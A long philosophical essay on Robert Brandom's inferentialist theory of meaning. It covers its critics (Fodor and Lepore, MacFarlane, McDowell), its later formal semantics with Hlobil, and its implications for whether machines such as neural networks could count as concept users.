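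The revision makes the circularity in Brandom's account more visible and more plausible. Ana has authority over Ben because he recognises her, and his recognition counts because she recognises him. This is what Kiesselbach meant by attitudes that support one another, and neither person needs to have authority first. But recognising someone means treating them as having authority, so the account still explains norms by other normative notions. It doesn't give Rosen a way to derive norms from mere dispositions, and Brandom doesn't intend it to. The chess example may make mutual recognition seem to establish more than it does, because chess players can check their opinions of each other against who wins. Two people who recognised each other as experts on a subject with no such test might only be being polite to each other.

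### What later judges decide

The other change in *A Spirit of Trust* concerns time. Brandom compares people who use a concept to judges in a common law system, where the law consists largely of earlier decisions. To say what the precedents require in a new case, a judge decides which of them matter, describes them as gradually revealing a principle, and presents the ruling as what the law had required all along. The next judge will assess this ruling in the same way and may find that it was a mistake.

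Brandom calls such a reconstruction *recollection*. *The Space of Reasons*, an online discussion of the book, explains that people come to see themselves as knowing something objective through recollection, because they regard the norm they now accept as one that earlier thinkers were already following imperfectly. Recollection doesn't give them direct access to the truth. Each judge finds the norm when looking back at past cases, but also helps to make it for future ones.

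This improves on Brandom's 1994 answer to the problem of the yellow leaf, in which an interpreter needed only to apply their own concepts to the guards. Now the interpreter also has to show how the norm makes sense of earlier decisions, including those it counts as mistakes, and expect later interpreters to examine the result. Many strange norms would fail this test, since nobody could give a reason for preferring "quus" to addition.

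Brandom also uses Hegel to answer people who think that talk of norms is unnecessary. Hegel took up the saying that no man is a hero to his valet. The valet sees a man who eats, sleeps and wants to be admired, and explains everything the hero does by such needs. A cynic may likewise explain a judge's ruling by what the judge had for breakfast. Brandom doesn't deny that such causes exist, but he argues that anyone who makes a claim is already treating some norms as binding, so the cynic cannot consistently explain everything this way, including the cynic's own claims. This shows that thinkers can't do without norms, but it doesn't answer Rosen's question of where norms come from.

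Recollection does not always lead to one answer either. The law in New York required inspection of fish oil, and in 1818 a court had to decide whether that included whale oil, because the merchant Samuel Judd had refused to pay the inspector's fee. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that they were. A zoologist today can say the jury was wrong because "fish" was meant for a natural kind that had never included whales, while a historian can say it was right because the word then covered most sea creatures and narrowed later. Both can explain the word's earlier uses and give reasons for their choice.

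Brandom can say that the two should argue it out, and that whichever view prevails will remain open to revision. But Hattiangadi's question was about the people who used the word in 1818. The zoologist, looking back, says that they were already bound not to call a whale a fish. Their practice up to that point, however, had left the matter open. Brandom holds that both descriptions are correct and that it is a mistake to expect a norm to be complete before anyone has applied it. On that view, the jurors could be bound by a norm that did not yet settle whether a whale was a fish, and a critic may reasonably doubt that this is what people mean when they say that someone was following a rule.

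## Whether inference can fix content: objections and formal replies, 1994 to 2024

Even if the New York jurors of 1818 did share definite norms for using the word "fish", Brandom would still have to say which of the inferences they accepted gave the word its meaning. "It's a fish, so it's an animal" looks like a good candidate, while "It's a fish, so its oil needs inspecting" does not. From the early 1990s, Jerry Fodor and the American philosopher Ernest Lepore argued that inferentialists need to distinguish inferences that give a word its meaning from those that don't, but cannot do so.

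Fodor and Lepore argue in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* that if we don't distinguish the inferences that fix a belief's content from those that don't, its content is its whole inferential role. Any difference between two people's beliefs then affects that role. If Ana thinks that dogs make good guards and Ben doesn't, she infers "Wulf would make a good guard" from "Wulf is a dog", and he doesn't. So "Wulf is a dog" has a different content for each of them. The difference spreads to "mammal", "pet" and every other word whose role involves "dog", until Ana and Ben share no beliefs at all. They can't even disagree about Wulf, because they have no common claim to disagree about. The view that each claim's content depends on its connections to all the others is called *holism*.

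Philosophers usually try to avoid this result by counting only *analytic* inferences, which are good purely because of what the words mean. But Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) persuaded many of them, including Fodor and Lepore, that no principled line separates these from inferences that rely on facts. In *Brandom's Burdens* (2001), a review of *Articulating Reasons*, Fodor and Lepore add that an inferentialist couldn't use the distinction anyway, because it relies on meaning, which the inferentialist wants to explain by inference. They also object to Brandom's example of lightning and thunder, since thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, whatever a community's linguistic rules are. If having a concept meant mastering every inference of this kind, only God would have any concepts.

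### All the inferences, or only the lawful ones

Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, rejects *hyperinferentialism*, the view that inferences from sentence to sentence are enough to fix content. They are enough for "and" but not for "red", since a person could know that scarlet things are red and that red things are coloured without being able to pick out anything red. On his own view, *strong inferentialism*, content also depends on incompatibilities and on the connection between seeing something red and what one should then do. In a culture where white is the colour of death and people shun white things, the step from seeing white to shunning is part of what their word for white means. This answers the complaint that Brandom leaves out applying words to things, although it uses "inference" in a much broader sense than usual.

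He then offers two ways to say which inferences belong to a concept. Sellars counted those that would still hold if things were different. If the coin in someone's pocket were copper, it would melt at 1083.4°C, so the inference from "It's copper" to "It melts at 1083.4°C" belongs to the concept *copper*. But even if every coin in the pocket is copper, putting a nickel there would not turn it into copper, so the inference from "It's in my pocket" to "It's copper" does not belong. Brandom accepts the surprising consequence that people change their concepts when they discover a law of nature.

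In *Brandom Beleaguered* (2007), Fodor and Lepore reply that whoever discovered the specific gravity of water learned something about water and was still talking about the same thing. They add that inferences can hold in imagined circumstances without being part of any meaning. If a train due at six had been on time, it would have arrived by now, but nobody needs to know that to understand "train".

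Brandom thinks Sellars's answer is workable, but *Making It Explicit* instead adopts Quine's, which counts all inferences toward content. Brandom therefore accepts holism and has to explain how people with different beliefs can understand each other.

### Understanding without identical contents

Whiting notes in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription* that both supporters and opponents of inferential theories tend to think communication requires an analytic/synthetic distinction. Brandom refuses to draw one and relies on three other ideas instead.

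One reply is that people can talk about the same things even if they mean different things by their words. The physicist Ernest Rutherford thought that electrons orbit the nucleus, and drew conclusions from "This is an electron" that a physicist today would not. Both are still talking about electrons, and can disagree about them.

Another idea is that understanding is a practical skill of moving between two points of view, the skill that de re reports express. If Ben, out hunting, says "There's a deer", and Ana can see that the animal is a horse, she uses his beliefs to predict that he will shoot and her own to predict what he will hit. Brandom compares what Ana and Ben share to a dance that Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers perform together by making different steps. Soldiers marching in time, by contrast, each do the same thing separately.

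Brandom also appeals to norms. Calling a coin copper commits a person to the claim that it melts at copper's actual melting point, so two people with very different beliefs about copper can take on the same commitment by using the word.

Fodor and Lepore find the appeal to reference circular, because Brandom was supposed to explain reference through inference. They reject the idea of moving between points of view by citing what they call a truism, that understanding consists in one person saying what they have in mind and the other understanding it. Brandom need not deny this, since he is trying to explain what such understanding is. But skill at moving between points of view cannot be his whole answer. Ana can use Ben's beliefs to predict him only if she already pairs his word "deer" with hers. If the contents of the two words never match exactly, she has to rely on overlaps in the noises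 they make and in what each does on seeing a deer. That is probably enough for getting along with Ben, but it doesn't explain what they disagree about.

Shared norms do explain how Ana and Ben can disagree. If "deer" binds them both to the same consequences, their disagreement is about what those consequences are or whether the animal in front of them is a deer. Fodor and Lepore objected in 2001 that people who disagree about whether "dog" implies "animal" have different norms. But two lawyers can disagree about what a statute requires without living under different statutes. The reply's weakness is its assumption that practice fixes a single norm for everyone. With "copper", the metal itself does much to make people's norms the same. Nothing so obvious did this for the two sides in the 1818 dispute over "fish", so Brandom's answer to holism can be no better than his account of where norms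 come from.

### Brown cows and ripe apples

Fodor and Lepore's other argument concerns how words combine. A language is *compositional* if the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its words and how they are combined. This would explain how people can understand new sentences, and why anyone who knows the words "brown" and "cow" can understand "brown cow".

Suppose Ana believes that brown cows are dangerous, but not that cows are, or that brown things are. For her, the step from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is part of the phrase's inferential role, yet doesn't seem to come from the role of either word. Fodor and Lepore conclude that meanings compose and inferential roles don't, so meanings are not inferential roles. Replacing inference with probability doesn't help. In a world with many gentle cows, many harmless brown things and a few fierce brown cows, the probability that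 a brown cow is dangerous does not follow from the probabilities for cows and for brown things. An inferentialist could count only analytic inferences, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown animal", but would then need the analytic-synthetic distinction that Quine attacked.

Brandom starts from whole sentences and works down to words by *substitution*. Two words have the same role if swapping one for the other never turns a good inference into a bad one. Children learn some sentences, notice the parts that recur, and use those parts to build new sentences. Brandom also uses substitution to distinguish names from predicates. If one may always replace "Mark Twain" with "Samuel Clemens", one may also do the reverse, whereas one may replace "red" with "coloured" but not the reverse.

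In 2001 Fodor and Lepore offered a counterexample: "Father was at Magdalen" implies "Father was at Oxford", but not vice versa. Brandom replies that replacing "Magdalen" with "Oxford" has to preserve the implication in every sentence, and "Peter has never set foot in Magdalen" does not imply that Peter has never set foot in Oxford. They object that nobody could check infinitely many sentences. This objection seems too demanding, since people accept general rules without checking every case.

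McCullagh argues in *Do inferential roles compose?* that a theory built on substitution can account for Fodor and Lepore's data even on their strict idea of composition. Brandom concedes more to them, using the example of a ripe Macintosh apple. It follows that the apple is red, but this does not follow from its being ripe or from its being a Macintosh alone. He says that studying the separate words would not reveal this, and that people may have to look at some apples to find out what follows from a new sentence.

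Fodor and Lepore answer that people who look at apples to find out which sentences are true already know what those sentences mean. They are right about ordinary understanding, because someone who has never seen a Macintosh can understand "This is a ripe Macintosh". Brandom can reply that such a person understands enough to make the claim and to answer for its consequences, without knowing all of them. He must then explain how much is enough, which is a milder version of the question about which inferences count.

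### MacFarlane on commitment

In *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, John MacFarlane (2009) asks whether Brandom's theory meets Brandom's own pragmatist standard, which is that a theory of meaning has no purpose except to explain how people properly use language. MacFarlane distinguishes two versions of this pragmatism. Weak pragmatism holds that notions such as truth and content get their significance from their connection with use. Davidson accepts this, and he explains meaning by truth conditions. Strong pragmatism requires a theorist to define the basic notions of meaning in terms of use. Only the strong version could give a pragmatist a reason to prefer inference to truth.

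To satisfy it, Brandom would have to say what a person who is committed to a claim is committed to *doing*. It can't be asserting everything that follows from the claim, which would be endless and pointless. Nor can it be justifying the claim when challenged, because to justify a claim is to show that one is entitled to that very commitment, so the definition would be circular.

Perhaps being committed is only a position in the game, like having two strikes in baseball. MacFarlane imagines scorekeepers who don't talk about commitments and entitlements but write sentences in a red or yellow column for each player. They would be playing Brandom's game, but "red" and "yellow" would get their meaning from the rules as a whole. Davidson says the same about "true". One could instead try to define the scorekeeper's attitude, so that treating a player as committed to a claim means being ready to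 penalise him unless he is entitled to it, but this leaves "entitled" undefined.

MacFarlane also notices that inferring plays no official part in the model. If someone challenges Tom's claim that an apple is ripe, he can reply that it is a red Winesap. A scorekeeper who thinks this is a good reason will count Tom as entitled to the claim, even if he never drew the inference and doesn't see the connection.

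The best course for Brandom is to accept weak pragmatism, which fits his view that there are norms all the way down. Doing so takes away one of his main arguments for choosing his theory over Davidson's, though it does not refute the theory. He seems to have accepted the point about inferring. The handout for his 2025 lecture *Reasoning and Representing* opens with a remark by the American philosopher Gilbert Harman, "There is no such thing as deductive inference," and distinguishes implication from what people do when they reason. For example, someone who sees that their beliefs imply something absurd should often give up one of those beliefs instead of drawing the conclusion.

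### McDowell on the choice between inference and representation

In *Motivating inferentialism*, McDowell doubts that Brandom has given good reasons for starting from inference. Much of Brandom's case rests on the faults of a rival view, which holds that we can understand representation before considering how anyone reasons. McDowell thinks this rival is a straw man. A philosopher can reject it and still hold that inference and representation make sense only together, with neither explaining the other. McDowell also denies that the early Frege was an inferentialist in Brandom's sense, and Fodor and Lepore agree.

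By 2007 Brandom had moved some way toward this position. He wrote that there is "no inference without reference", and that nothing could stand in inferential relations unless it also represented something. He claimed only that a theorist could state, in purely inferential terms, what is sufficient for something to have both inferential relations and representational content. The most convincing way to support such a claim is to build the theory in detail.

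### Contents as sets of incompatible claims

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom built part of it by treating a claim's content as the set of claims, or combinations of claims, that are incompatible with it. He kept his earlier definition of entailment in terms of incompatibility, and could then define logical words:

- "Not *p*" is incompatible with exactly those claims and combinations that entail *p*.
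- "*p* and *q*" is incompatible with whatever is incompatible with *p* and *q* taken together.

The five earlier claims about Wulf were "dog", "cat", "mammal", "fish" and "reptile". They all exclude one another, except that "mammal" is compatible with "dog" and with "cat". "Not a mammal" excludes "dog", "cat" and "mammal", because each of these entails "mammal". "Not a dog" excludes only "dog", because none of the other four claims entails "dog".

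"Mammal" and "not a dog" together rule out "fish" and "reptile", because "mammal" does, and they also rule out "dog". They don't rule out "cat".

| Claim | Incompatible with |
|---|---|
| not a mammal | dog, cat, mammal |
| not a dog | dog |
| a mammal and not a dog | dog, fish, reptile |

"Cat" excludes the same three claims as "a mammal and not a dog", so in this small language the two have the same content. Adding "Wulf is a horse" gives them different contents, because a horse is a mammal and not a dog, but isn't a cat.

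The example also shows how Brandom answers Fodor and Lepore on composition. One has to know what "dog" and "cat" exclude to work out what "not a mammal" excludes, although neither word occurs in it, so its content depends on more than the contents of its parts. But once the incompatibilities among simple claims are fixed, the definitions determine them for every claim with one logical word, then for every claim with two, and so on without limit. A finite set of facts about simple claims therefore determines the contents of infinitely many compound ones, which was supposed to be possible only if meanings compose.

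This answer works for logical words but is less convincing as an account of how people understand sentences. In principle, a speaker might need to know which *combinations* of simple claims are incompatible, and fifty simple claims have more than a quadrillion combinations. The definitions also don't cover how "brown" and "cow" contribute to a simple claim.

The system has a worse fault by Brandom's own standards, which is that it assumes incompatible claims stay incompatible whatever one adds to them. The result is classical logic, which is monotonic, whereas Brandom had argued since the 1990s that everyday reasoning is nonmonotonic. For example, if "The match is struck", "It is in a strong field" and "It lights" are incompatible, the system still treats them as incompatible when the match is inside a Faraday cage.

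### Reasons that further premises can defeat

Brandom gave up that assumption in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024), written with Ulf Hlobil. The book defines implication using two speech acts, asserting and denying. Premises imply a conclusion when asserting all of them and denying the conclusion is *out of bounds*, meaning nobody could be entitled to that combination of commitments. Asserting a further premise may bring the position back within bounds. In a review of the book, John Horty (2026) describes Brandom's approach as a unique combination of inferentialism and expressivism, here the idea that logical words let people state which inferences they accept.

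Suppose someone asserts that a dry, well-made match is struck, and denies that it will light. The table shows what happens as they assert more.

| Added to "The match is struck" | Is denying "It will light" out of bounds? |
|---|---|
| nothing | yes |
| It is in a strong field. | no |
| It is in a Faraday cage. | yes |
| It is in a strong field and in a Faraday cage. | yes |

In his lecture handout *Roles and Reasons*, Brandom calls the set of additions that keep an implication good, or make a bad one good, the implication's *range of subjunctive robustness*. In this example, the range for the step from "struck" to "will light" consists of adding nothing, adding the cage, and adding both field and cage. The step from "struck" and "in a strong field" to "will light" is bad as it stands, but adding the cage makes it good, so its range includes the cage.

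A claim's *conceptual role* then has two parts: all the combinations of other premises and conclusions that make a good implication when the claim is added as a premise, and all those that do so when it is added as a conclusion. For example, the role of "It will light" as a conclusion includes "struck" alone and "struck" with both the field and the cage, but not "struck" with only the field.

"Not *p*" has the two roles of *p* swapped, because asserting "not *p*" has the role of denying *p*. Premises imply "If *p*, then *q*" exactly when those premises together with *p* imply *q*. "The match is struck" and "It is in a strong field" therefore imply "If it is in a Faraday cage, it will light", although these two premises alone do not imply that the match will light.

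This solves Ana's problem with the match, because no permanent incompatibility between the field and the flame stops her from restoring an entitlement. But it gives her no way to weigh the field against the cage. The table records that the cage overrides the field, and only physics explains why.

The new definition also gives a better answer about brown cows than Brandom gave in 2007. Ana holds that "This is brown" and "This is a cow" together imply "This is dangerous". Under the new definition, a claim's role includes what it implies together with other premises, so this implication is already part of the role of "This is a cow". The role of "This is brown and a cow" therefore follows from the roles of its two parts. The same is true of "ripe" and "Macintosh", so Brandom didn't need to concede that their roles fail to combine.

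The drawback is that the account becomes more holistic. Each part's role now includes everything it implies in combination with any other claims, so learning that brown cows are dangerous changes the roles of both "This is brown" and "This is a cow". These roles compose, but two people with different beliefs will rarely assign the same ones. To explain how they communicate, Brandom still has to say that both are bound by one correct set of implications.

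These definitions apply to whole sentences. *First-Order Implication-Space Semantics* (2026) extends them to "all" and "some", and allows counterexamples to the usual rules for those words. Under one such rule, whatever follows from a claim about one person also follows from the same claim about everyone. But "Ana is coming to dinner" may be a good reason to think there will be enough food, while "Everyone in Pittsburgh is coming to dinner" is not.

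MacFarlane's question remains. *Roles and Reasons* describes commitments to *accept* or *reject* something. Accepting is at least something a person does, but accepting that the match will light is already an attitude with a content. The formal definitions also don't explain what puts a position out of bounds. They start from a complete list of good implications, and a mathematician can study any such list without asking whether a community's attitudes, or anything else, made those implications good.

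The formal work bears most directly on McDowell's doubt, because Hlobil and Brandom give a second definition of implication that does not mention speakers. It uses *truth-makers*, the states of the world that make claims true or false. An implication is good if combining any state that makes the premises true with any state that makes the conclusion false gives an impossible state. The two definitions generate the same structure of conceptual roles.

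To fit defeasible reasons, this second version has to allow an impossible state to be part of a possible one. For example, it counts as impossible for a struck match to light in a strong field, but possible if the match is also inside a cage. Many philosophers will find that hard to accept as a description of the world. If they can accept it, a theorist may start either from what speakers can be entitled to or from how the world can be, and arrive at the same roles. That supports McDowell's suspicion that we don't have to choose between inference and representation, and it weakens the case for Brandom's original preference for inference.

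## Why the account leaves machines undecided, 1994 to 2018

Hlobil and Brandom's definition of implication in terms of asserting and denying applies to any speakers, whether they have brains or circuits. Brandom had allowed for both from the start. In *Making It Explicit*, he asks what something unlike a human being, such as a computer, would have to be able to do to qualify as a knower. He answers by describing a practice, but accepting the whole description doesn't settle whether a computer could take part.

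The argument for this neutrality has four steps.

1. The account states what counts as believing, claiming or intending something. It doesn't state what mechanism makes a creature able to do these things.
2. It does so by describing what participants in a practice do and how they treat one another.
3. None of its conditions mentions biology, feeling or an inner language.
4. So the account alone neither admits nor excludes a particular machine. Someone has to find out whether the machine meets the conditions.

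The first step is clearest in his John Dewey lectures at Fudan University, *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (Brandom 2018). There he asks what would count as using concepts, and leaves it to psychologists and computer scientists to discover how "the trick" is done. A definition of checkmate is similarly neutral. It covers games between people and games between programs, but no one could learn from it how to build a program that can play.

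On Brandom's account, an observation is a reliable response that has a place in reasoning, so perception does not require feeling. A photocell can supply the response without seeing red as people do. In the same lectures he describes computers as non-sentient because they are not alive, but still treats artificial sapience as having "challenges and prospects".

### What a machine would have to do

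Brandom doesn't collect his conditions in one place, but together his writings require a participant to do the following:

- It makes claims, which it can offer as reasons and for which others can ask it for reasons.
- It can tell in practice what follows from a claim and what the claim rules out.
- It distinguishes commitment from entitlement, so it can hold speakers to claims they had no right to make.
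- It keeps score on others as well as on itself, and keeps the scores separate.
- It adjusts its other commitments when it gains or gives up one, and treats conflicts among them as something it ought to repair.
- It makes some claims in direct response to its surroundings and, if it is to have intentions, reliably does what it acknowledges a commitment to do.
- It belongs to a practice whose other members keep score on it in turn.

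As Samuels and Scharp (2017) explain in *Analytic Pragmatism and Universal LX Vocabulary*, Brandom thinks that believers must notice inconsistencies in their commitments and take themselves to be obliged to remove them. A program that flags conflicting clauses in a contract detects an inconsistency, but the clauses are not its own commitments.

The conditions don't exclude machines, but it is a further claim that a machine can meet them, and Brandom doubts one version of that claim. The conditions also don't imply that a machine has beliefs as soon as people treat it as having them. Suppose a screen at a railway station displays that the last train leaves at eleven. Ben relies on it, and no train comes. He can complain to the railway company, which has to defend the timetable or correct it. The screen can't defend anything, and it doesn't hold Ben to anything he says. Its message has content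 only because of what staff and passengers do with it, so its content is derivative.

The same is true of cleverer devices. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden mentions maze-running robots, whose behaviour an observer can predict by attributing beliefs to them. For Dennett, being predictable in this way is enough for real belief, but for Brandom the content comes from the observer, as it did when Ana interpreted Fido. A machine would therefore have original content only if it did some of the attributing itself. It might join a human practice and hold people to their claims as they hold it to its own. Machines might also do this among themselves, without people, and their claims would then get content in the same way as those of Ana's islanders.

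People might still bring a machine into the practice as adults bring in small children, by treating its words as claims before it can defend them. But the machine would also have to acquire the abilities that this treatment is meant to encourage. People talk to parrots too, and no parrot has learned to answer a challenge.

### The Turing test

Brandom discusses machines most directly in *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism* (Brandom 2007), a lecture that became chapter 3 of *Between Saying and Doing*. He begins with the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if people talking to it can't tell it from a human speaker. Brandom accepts this as a criterion of sapience. If no conversation, however long and wide-ranging, could distinguish something from other speakers, he sees no point in denying that it really talks and thinks.

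He doesn't offer the test as a criterion of sentience. He thinks functionalism works better for belief than for pain. Heart valves and electronic valves may share no physical property that sets them apart from other things, but each is a valve because of what it does in a larger system. A state could likewise be a belief because of what it does in a larger system, even if this isn't true of pain.

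Brandom can accept the test without contradicting the point about the station screen, because he sets no time limit. Fooling a judge does depend on how the judge treats the machine, but with unlimited time the judge would eventually detect a machine that could not defend its claims, or that never noticed when its partner contradicted an earlier remark. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a machine does most of what the conditions require.

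A typed conversation is weaker evidence about perception and action. It can show that a machine infers "red" from "scarlet", but not that the machine can pick out anything red. Brandom's theory requires both, so a test that fits it would have to include talk about things both parties can observe.

He also separates the test from the usual argument for machine thought, which he calls classical symbolic AI. On this view, thinking is manipulating symbols according to rules, which is what computers do. Thomas Hobbes had held in the seventeenth century that reasoning is a kind of reckoning, and computers seemed to show how a physical thing could reason this way. A machine can handle symbols correctly without detecting any meanings if the rules it follows mirror the relations among the things the symbols stand for. Descartes had found such a correspondence between equations and geometric figures.

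A machine that mirrors something usually only simulates it. A program that models a forest fire, for example, burns nothing. Defenders of symbolic AI must say that thinking is the exception, so that simulating it amounts to doing it. Their only reason is the theory that thinking is symbol manipulation. Brandom considers that theory controversial and thinks it distracts from the more important question of whether an algorithm can produce the ability to talk.

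### Long division as a model

Brandom states this question with the help of long division. To divide 91 by 7, a pupil goes through these steps:

1. Multiply 7 by 1 and by 2. Since 7 fits into 9 and 14 does not, write down 1.
2. Subtract 7 from 9, which leaves 2, and bring down the 1 to make 21.
3. Multiply 7 by 3 to get 21, write down 3, and subtract, which leaves nothing. The answer is 13.

The pupil needs to be able to multiply, subtract, and follow a procedure with instructions such as "if the product is too big, use the number before it". Pupils can learn to multiply and subtract before they can divide. An algorithm therefore combines abilities they already have into the ability to divide.

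Brandom uses the term *pragmatic AI* for the claim that there is a set of basic abilities that meets two conditions. First, an algorithm can combine the abilities into an autonomous discursive practice, meaning a practice of using language that one could engage in without engaging in any other. Second, something that doesn't use language could have each of the abilities. Without the second condition the claim would be trivial, since one could list talking itself among the basic abilities.

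Not every ability breaks down in this way. Brandom thinks that wiggling a finger and responding to red things probably don't, because people don't do them by doing something else. Whether riding a bicycle breaks down this way is an open empirical question. None of this depends on symbols, which are relevant only because talking happens to involve them.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that classical AI would have to turn every practical skill into explicit rules. Pragmatic AI does not require this, because it starts from skills. To refute it, a critic must instead find something every speaker does that no algorithm could produce from what non-speakers can do.

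### Fridgeons

Brandom's best candidate is *updating*, which means adjusting one's other beliefs when one belief changes. Ana was updating when she worked out what Ben had lost by calling Wulf a dog. The argument has six steps.

1. Someone who has no idea what difference a claim would make to their other commitments doesn't understand it. Every speaker must therefore be able to update.
2. The difference depends on what else the speaker believes. For each inference, speakers have to tell which further facts would spoil it and which would not.
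3. Language lets them describe endlessly many relations between things, and any event changes a great number of these.
4. They must ignore nearly all such changes, but they can't dismiss any kind of change for good, since each could matter to some inference.
5. Nobody can ignore what they are unable to attend to, and only language users can attend to most of these relations.
6. So there is no reason to expect that an algorithm could produce this ability from the abilities of non-speakers.

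Brandom takes an example of the third step from Fodor, who defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is on. When the fridge starts up, the floor of every house comes to consist of fridgeons, but nobody should stop to check whether it will still bear their weight. Similarly, when the oldest inhabitant of Provo, Utah, dies, a person far away may come to have the same eye colour as the town's new oldest inhabitant, which has no bearing on whether glasses will help that person see. But someone studying eye colour and long life in Provo might care about this property, which is why, under the fourth step, nobody can dismiss it altogether.

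Computer scientists had met a version of this difficulty, the *frame problem*, in 1969. Perini-Santos and Barth (2025), in *A Inteligência Artificial como Metavocabulário Pragmático em Robert Brandom*, illustrate it with two colleagues, Alan and Beto, in a bar. A programmer might start with the rule that one colleague may offer another a beer. The rule needs an exception if they are going back to work, and another if Beto used to have a drinking problem. The first exception doesn't apply if the work is easy, and the second doesn't apply if Beto says he will happily drink water while Alan has a beer. Such additions seem endless.

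Giving the program separate rules for each type of situation doesn't solve the problem, because the program must first recognise the type. Suppose some friends go out for a birthday dinner and find that the restaurant has run out of shrimp stew. They should probably go elsewhere if the stew was to be the present, but they can stay and order something else if the present was paying the bill. The program would have to identify which fact about the evening mattered before it could select the right rules.

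Brandom says he has no knock-down argument, and the weak point is the move to the last step. Pupils who can only multiply and subtract can't divide, yet an algorithm can build division from those two abilities. Similarly, the fact that non-speakers can't think about fridgeons shows that ignoring fridgeons is not one of the *basic* abilities, but it doesn't show that no algorithm could produce that ability from others. Brandom recognises this in a footnote and adds that nobody has any idea how it could be done. That was reasonable in 2007, but later work can overturn such an argument.

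### Training instead of an algorithm

Children start without language and acquire it, which the argument might seem to rule out. Brandom answers that people can gain new abilities from old ones by *training* as well as by following an algorithm. Someone who can draw horses may be able to learn to draw people, forge signatures or fold origami, although no one could list the simpler steps that make up drawing a good likeness of a friend.

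We can state in advance what else a learner must be able to do to use an algorithm, but we can only find out whether training will work by trying it, because success depends on contingent facts about the learner's body, upbringing and circumstances. Brandom finds this idea throughout Wittgenstein's later work. For example, without a rule for making the step, people who have learned names for one another understand when someone names a river, and people who can say that they have gold in their teeth can learn to say that they have a pain there.

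A course of training can follow an algorithm even when the resulting skill does not. Schools can teach addition to almost any child who can count, by giving a lesson, testing the pupil, and choosing the next exercise based on the result. According to Brandom, they have no equally reliable procedure for subtraction or fractions.

Learned neural networks fit this description surprisingly well. A network consists of many simple units and the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the others. A training program adjusts these numbers over a large set of examples until the results improve. Perini-Santos and Barth point out that the same training program produces different skills from different examples, so the skills are not rearrangements of what the training program does. Developers write the training program but not the procedure the network ends up following.

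This comparison also causes trouble for Brandom's contrast between training and algorithms. A computer runs a trained network by multiplying and adding numbers, which a pocket calculator can do without being a speaker. If a network with suitable sensors could do everything the conditions require, an algorithm would have produced language from non-linguistic abilities, and pragmatic AI would be true. Training would explain how people found the algorithm. Brandom could then doubt only that anyone could have designed it step by step, or could explain how it works.

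Perini-Santos and Barth think that networks have not solved the frame problem. Their evidence includes research from 2019 on networks that learned to recognise elephants by skin texture and so might fail to recognise one in silhouette. Developers can make such a network give more weight to shape, but this doesn't solve the general problem of relevance. The example shows that a network can learn the wrong feature, but not that it would always do so with more varied training. Perini-Santos and Barth also accept that networks handle far more cases than hand-written rules do. Brandom's standard is modest too, since he allows that speakers' ability to tell what matters may be fallible and incomplete.

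The article also discusses what it takes to explain a network's decision. Someone whose job application a network has rejected needs to know which factors counted, so they can object if race was one of them. A list of the network's numbers would not help. Identifying the factors is close to what Brandom means by making commitments explicit. But the explanation usually comes from a specialist using a separate method, and it may be vague. For example, the method may show that a network relied on a person's teeth to classify them as a young adult, but not whether the colour of the teeth or the shape of the smile mattered. In Brandom's terms, the specialist is attributing a reason to the network, which has not given one itself.

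### Four grades of concept use

In the 2018 lectures, Brandom distinguishes four grades of concept use, each of which presupposes the ones before it. These grades give a more detailed guide to what a machine's successes would prove.

| Grade | What the user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Respond reliably to a kind of thing | Sorting boxes by the colour of their stickers |
| Describing | Draw conclusions from the classification | Knowing that a red sticker means "throw this away" |
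| Separating content from assertion | Use a claim without asserting it | "If the red light is on, there is a biscuit in the drawer" |
| Forming complex predicates | Recognise a pattern that no single word expresses | What "Kant admired Kant" shares with "Rousseau admired Rousseau" |

Learning a label does not make it a description, even if the label combines several features. A network that sorts photographs of elephants is therefore still only labelling them, however it learned to do so, unless it can draw further conclusions from calling something an elephant.

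At the third grade, someone can accept the sentence about the biscuit without either believing that the light is on or going straight to the drawer. At the fourth, they can see that "Kant admired Kant" and "Rousseau admired Rousseau" both describe a man admiring himself, while "Kant admired Rousseau" does not. All three sentences contain the same verb, but only the first two repeat a name. Logicians usually reveal such patterns by replacing one name with another. Brandom remarks that some neural networks contain no explicit symbols to replace, and he asks how far they could form these concepts by other means. He leaves the question open, although he calls the strongest form of the claim, pragmatic AI, "implausible".

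The grades weaken his earlier argument. "Having the same eye colour as the oldest living inhabitant of Provo" is a complex predicate and belongs to the fourth grade, but creatures at the second grade already make claims and give reasons for them. They would not have an endless supply of odd relational properties to ignore, so an algorithm might produce their simple practice even if it could not produce English. Brandom could reply that even a few dozen simple claims have too many combinations to check one by one. That is a good reply, but it relies on the amount of work and no longer on properties that non-speakers cannot think about.

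### Two critics

The argument about updating assumes that every speaker can tell which inferences would still be good if circumstances changed. In *Between Saying and Doing*, Brandom uses the same idea to defend the larger claim that anyone with this ability can already do everything needed to use the words "possible" and "necessary", and that these words make the ability explicit.

Samuels and Scharp argue that Brandom can't hold both parts of this claim. To use "necessary", a person must be able to assert things, and the ability to tell good inferences from bad doesn't by itself include that. Brandom could add asserting to the basic ability, since he thinks asserting and inferring always go together. But then "necessary" would make only part of that ability explicit, because it doesn't express what a speaker does in asserting something. The same objection applies to "if".

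This is a real fault in the larger claim, but it barely weakens the doubt about machines. That doubt requires only that every speaker *have* the ability, which their objection does not challenge. They also think the objection does not apply to the parallel claim about words such as "ought", since giving reasons already involves asserting. So the objection doesn't affect the conditions about commitment and entitlement either.

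Roden worries that Brandom's conditions exclude too much. If they held for every possible agent, then any future agent that people or machines created would have to use language and belong to a community that assesses reasons. Roden imagines "hyperplastic" agents that could change any detail of their own structure. Talk of beliefs and desires might be useless to them, because they could not use it to predict the effects of such fine changes.

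Brandom can accept that such agents are possible. His conditions apply to attitudes whose content can be stated in a that-clause, and something without such attitudes might still act in remarkable ways. The theory privileges taking part in a practice of giving reasons, so Roden isn't quite right when he also describes it as privileging human beings.

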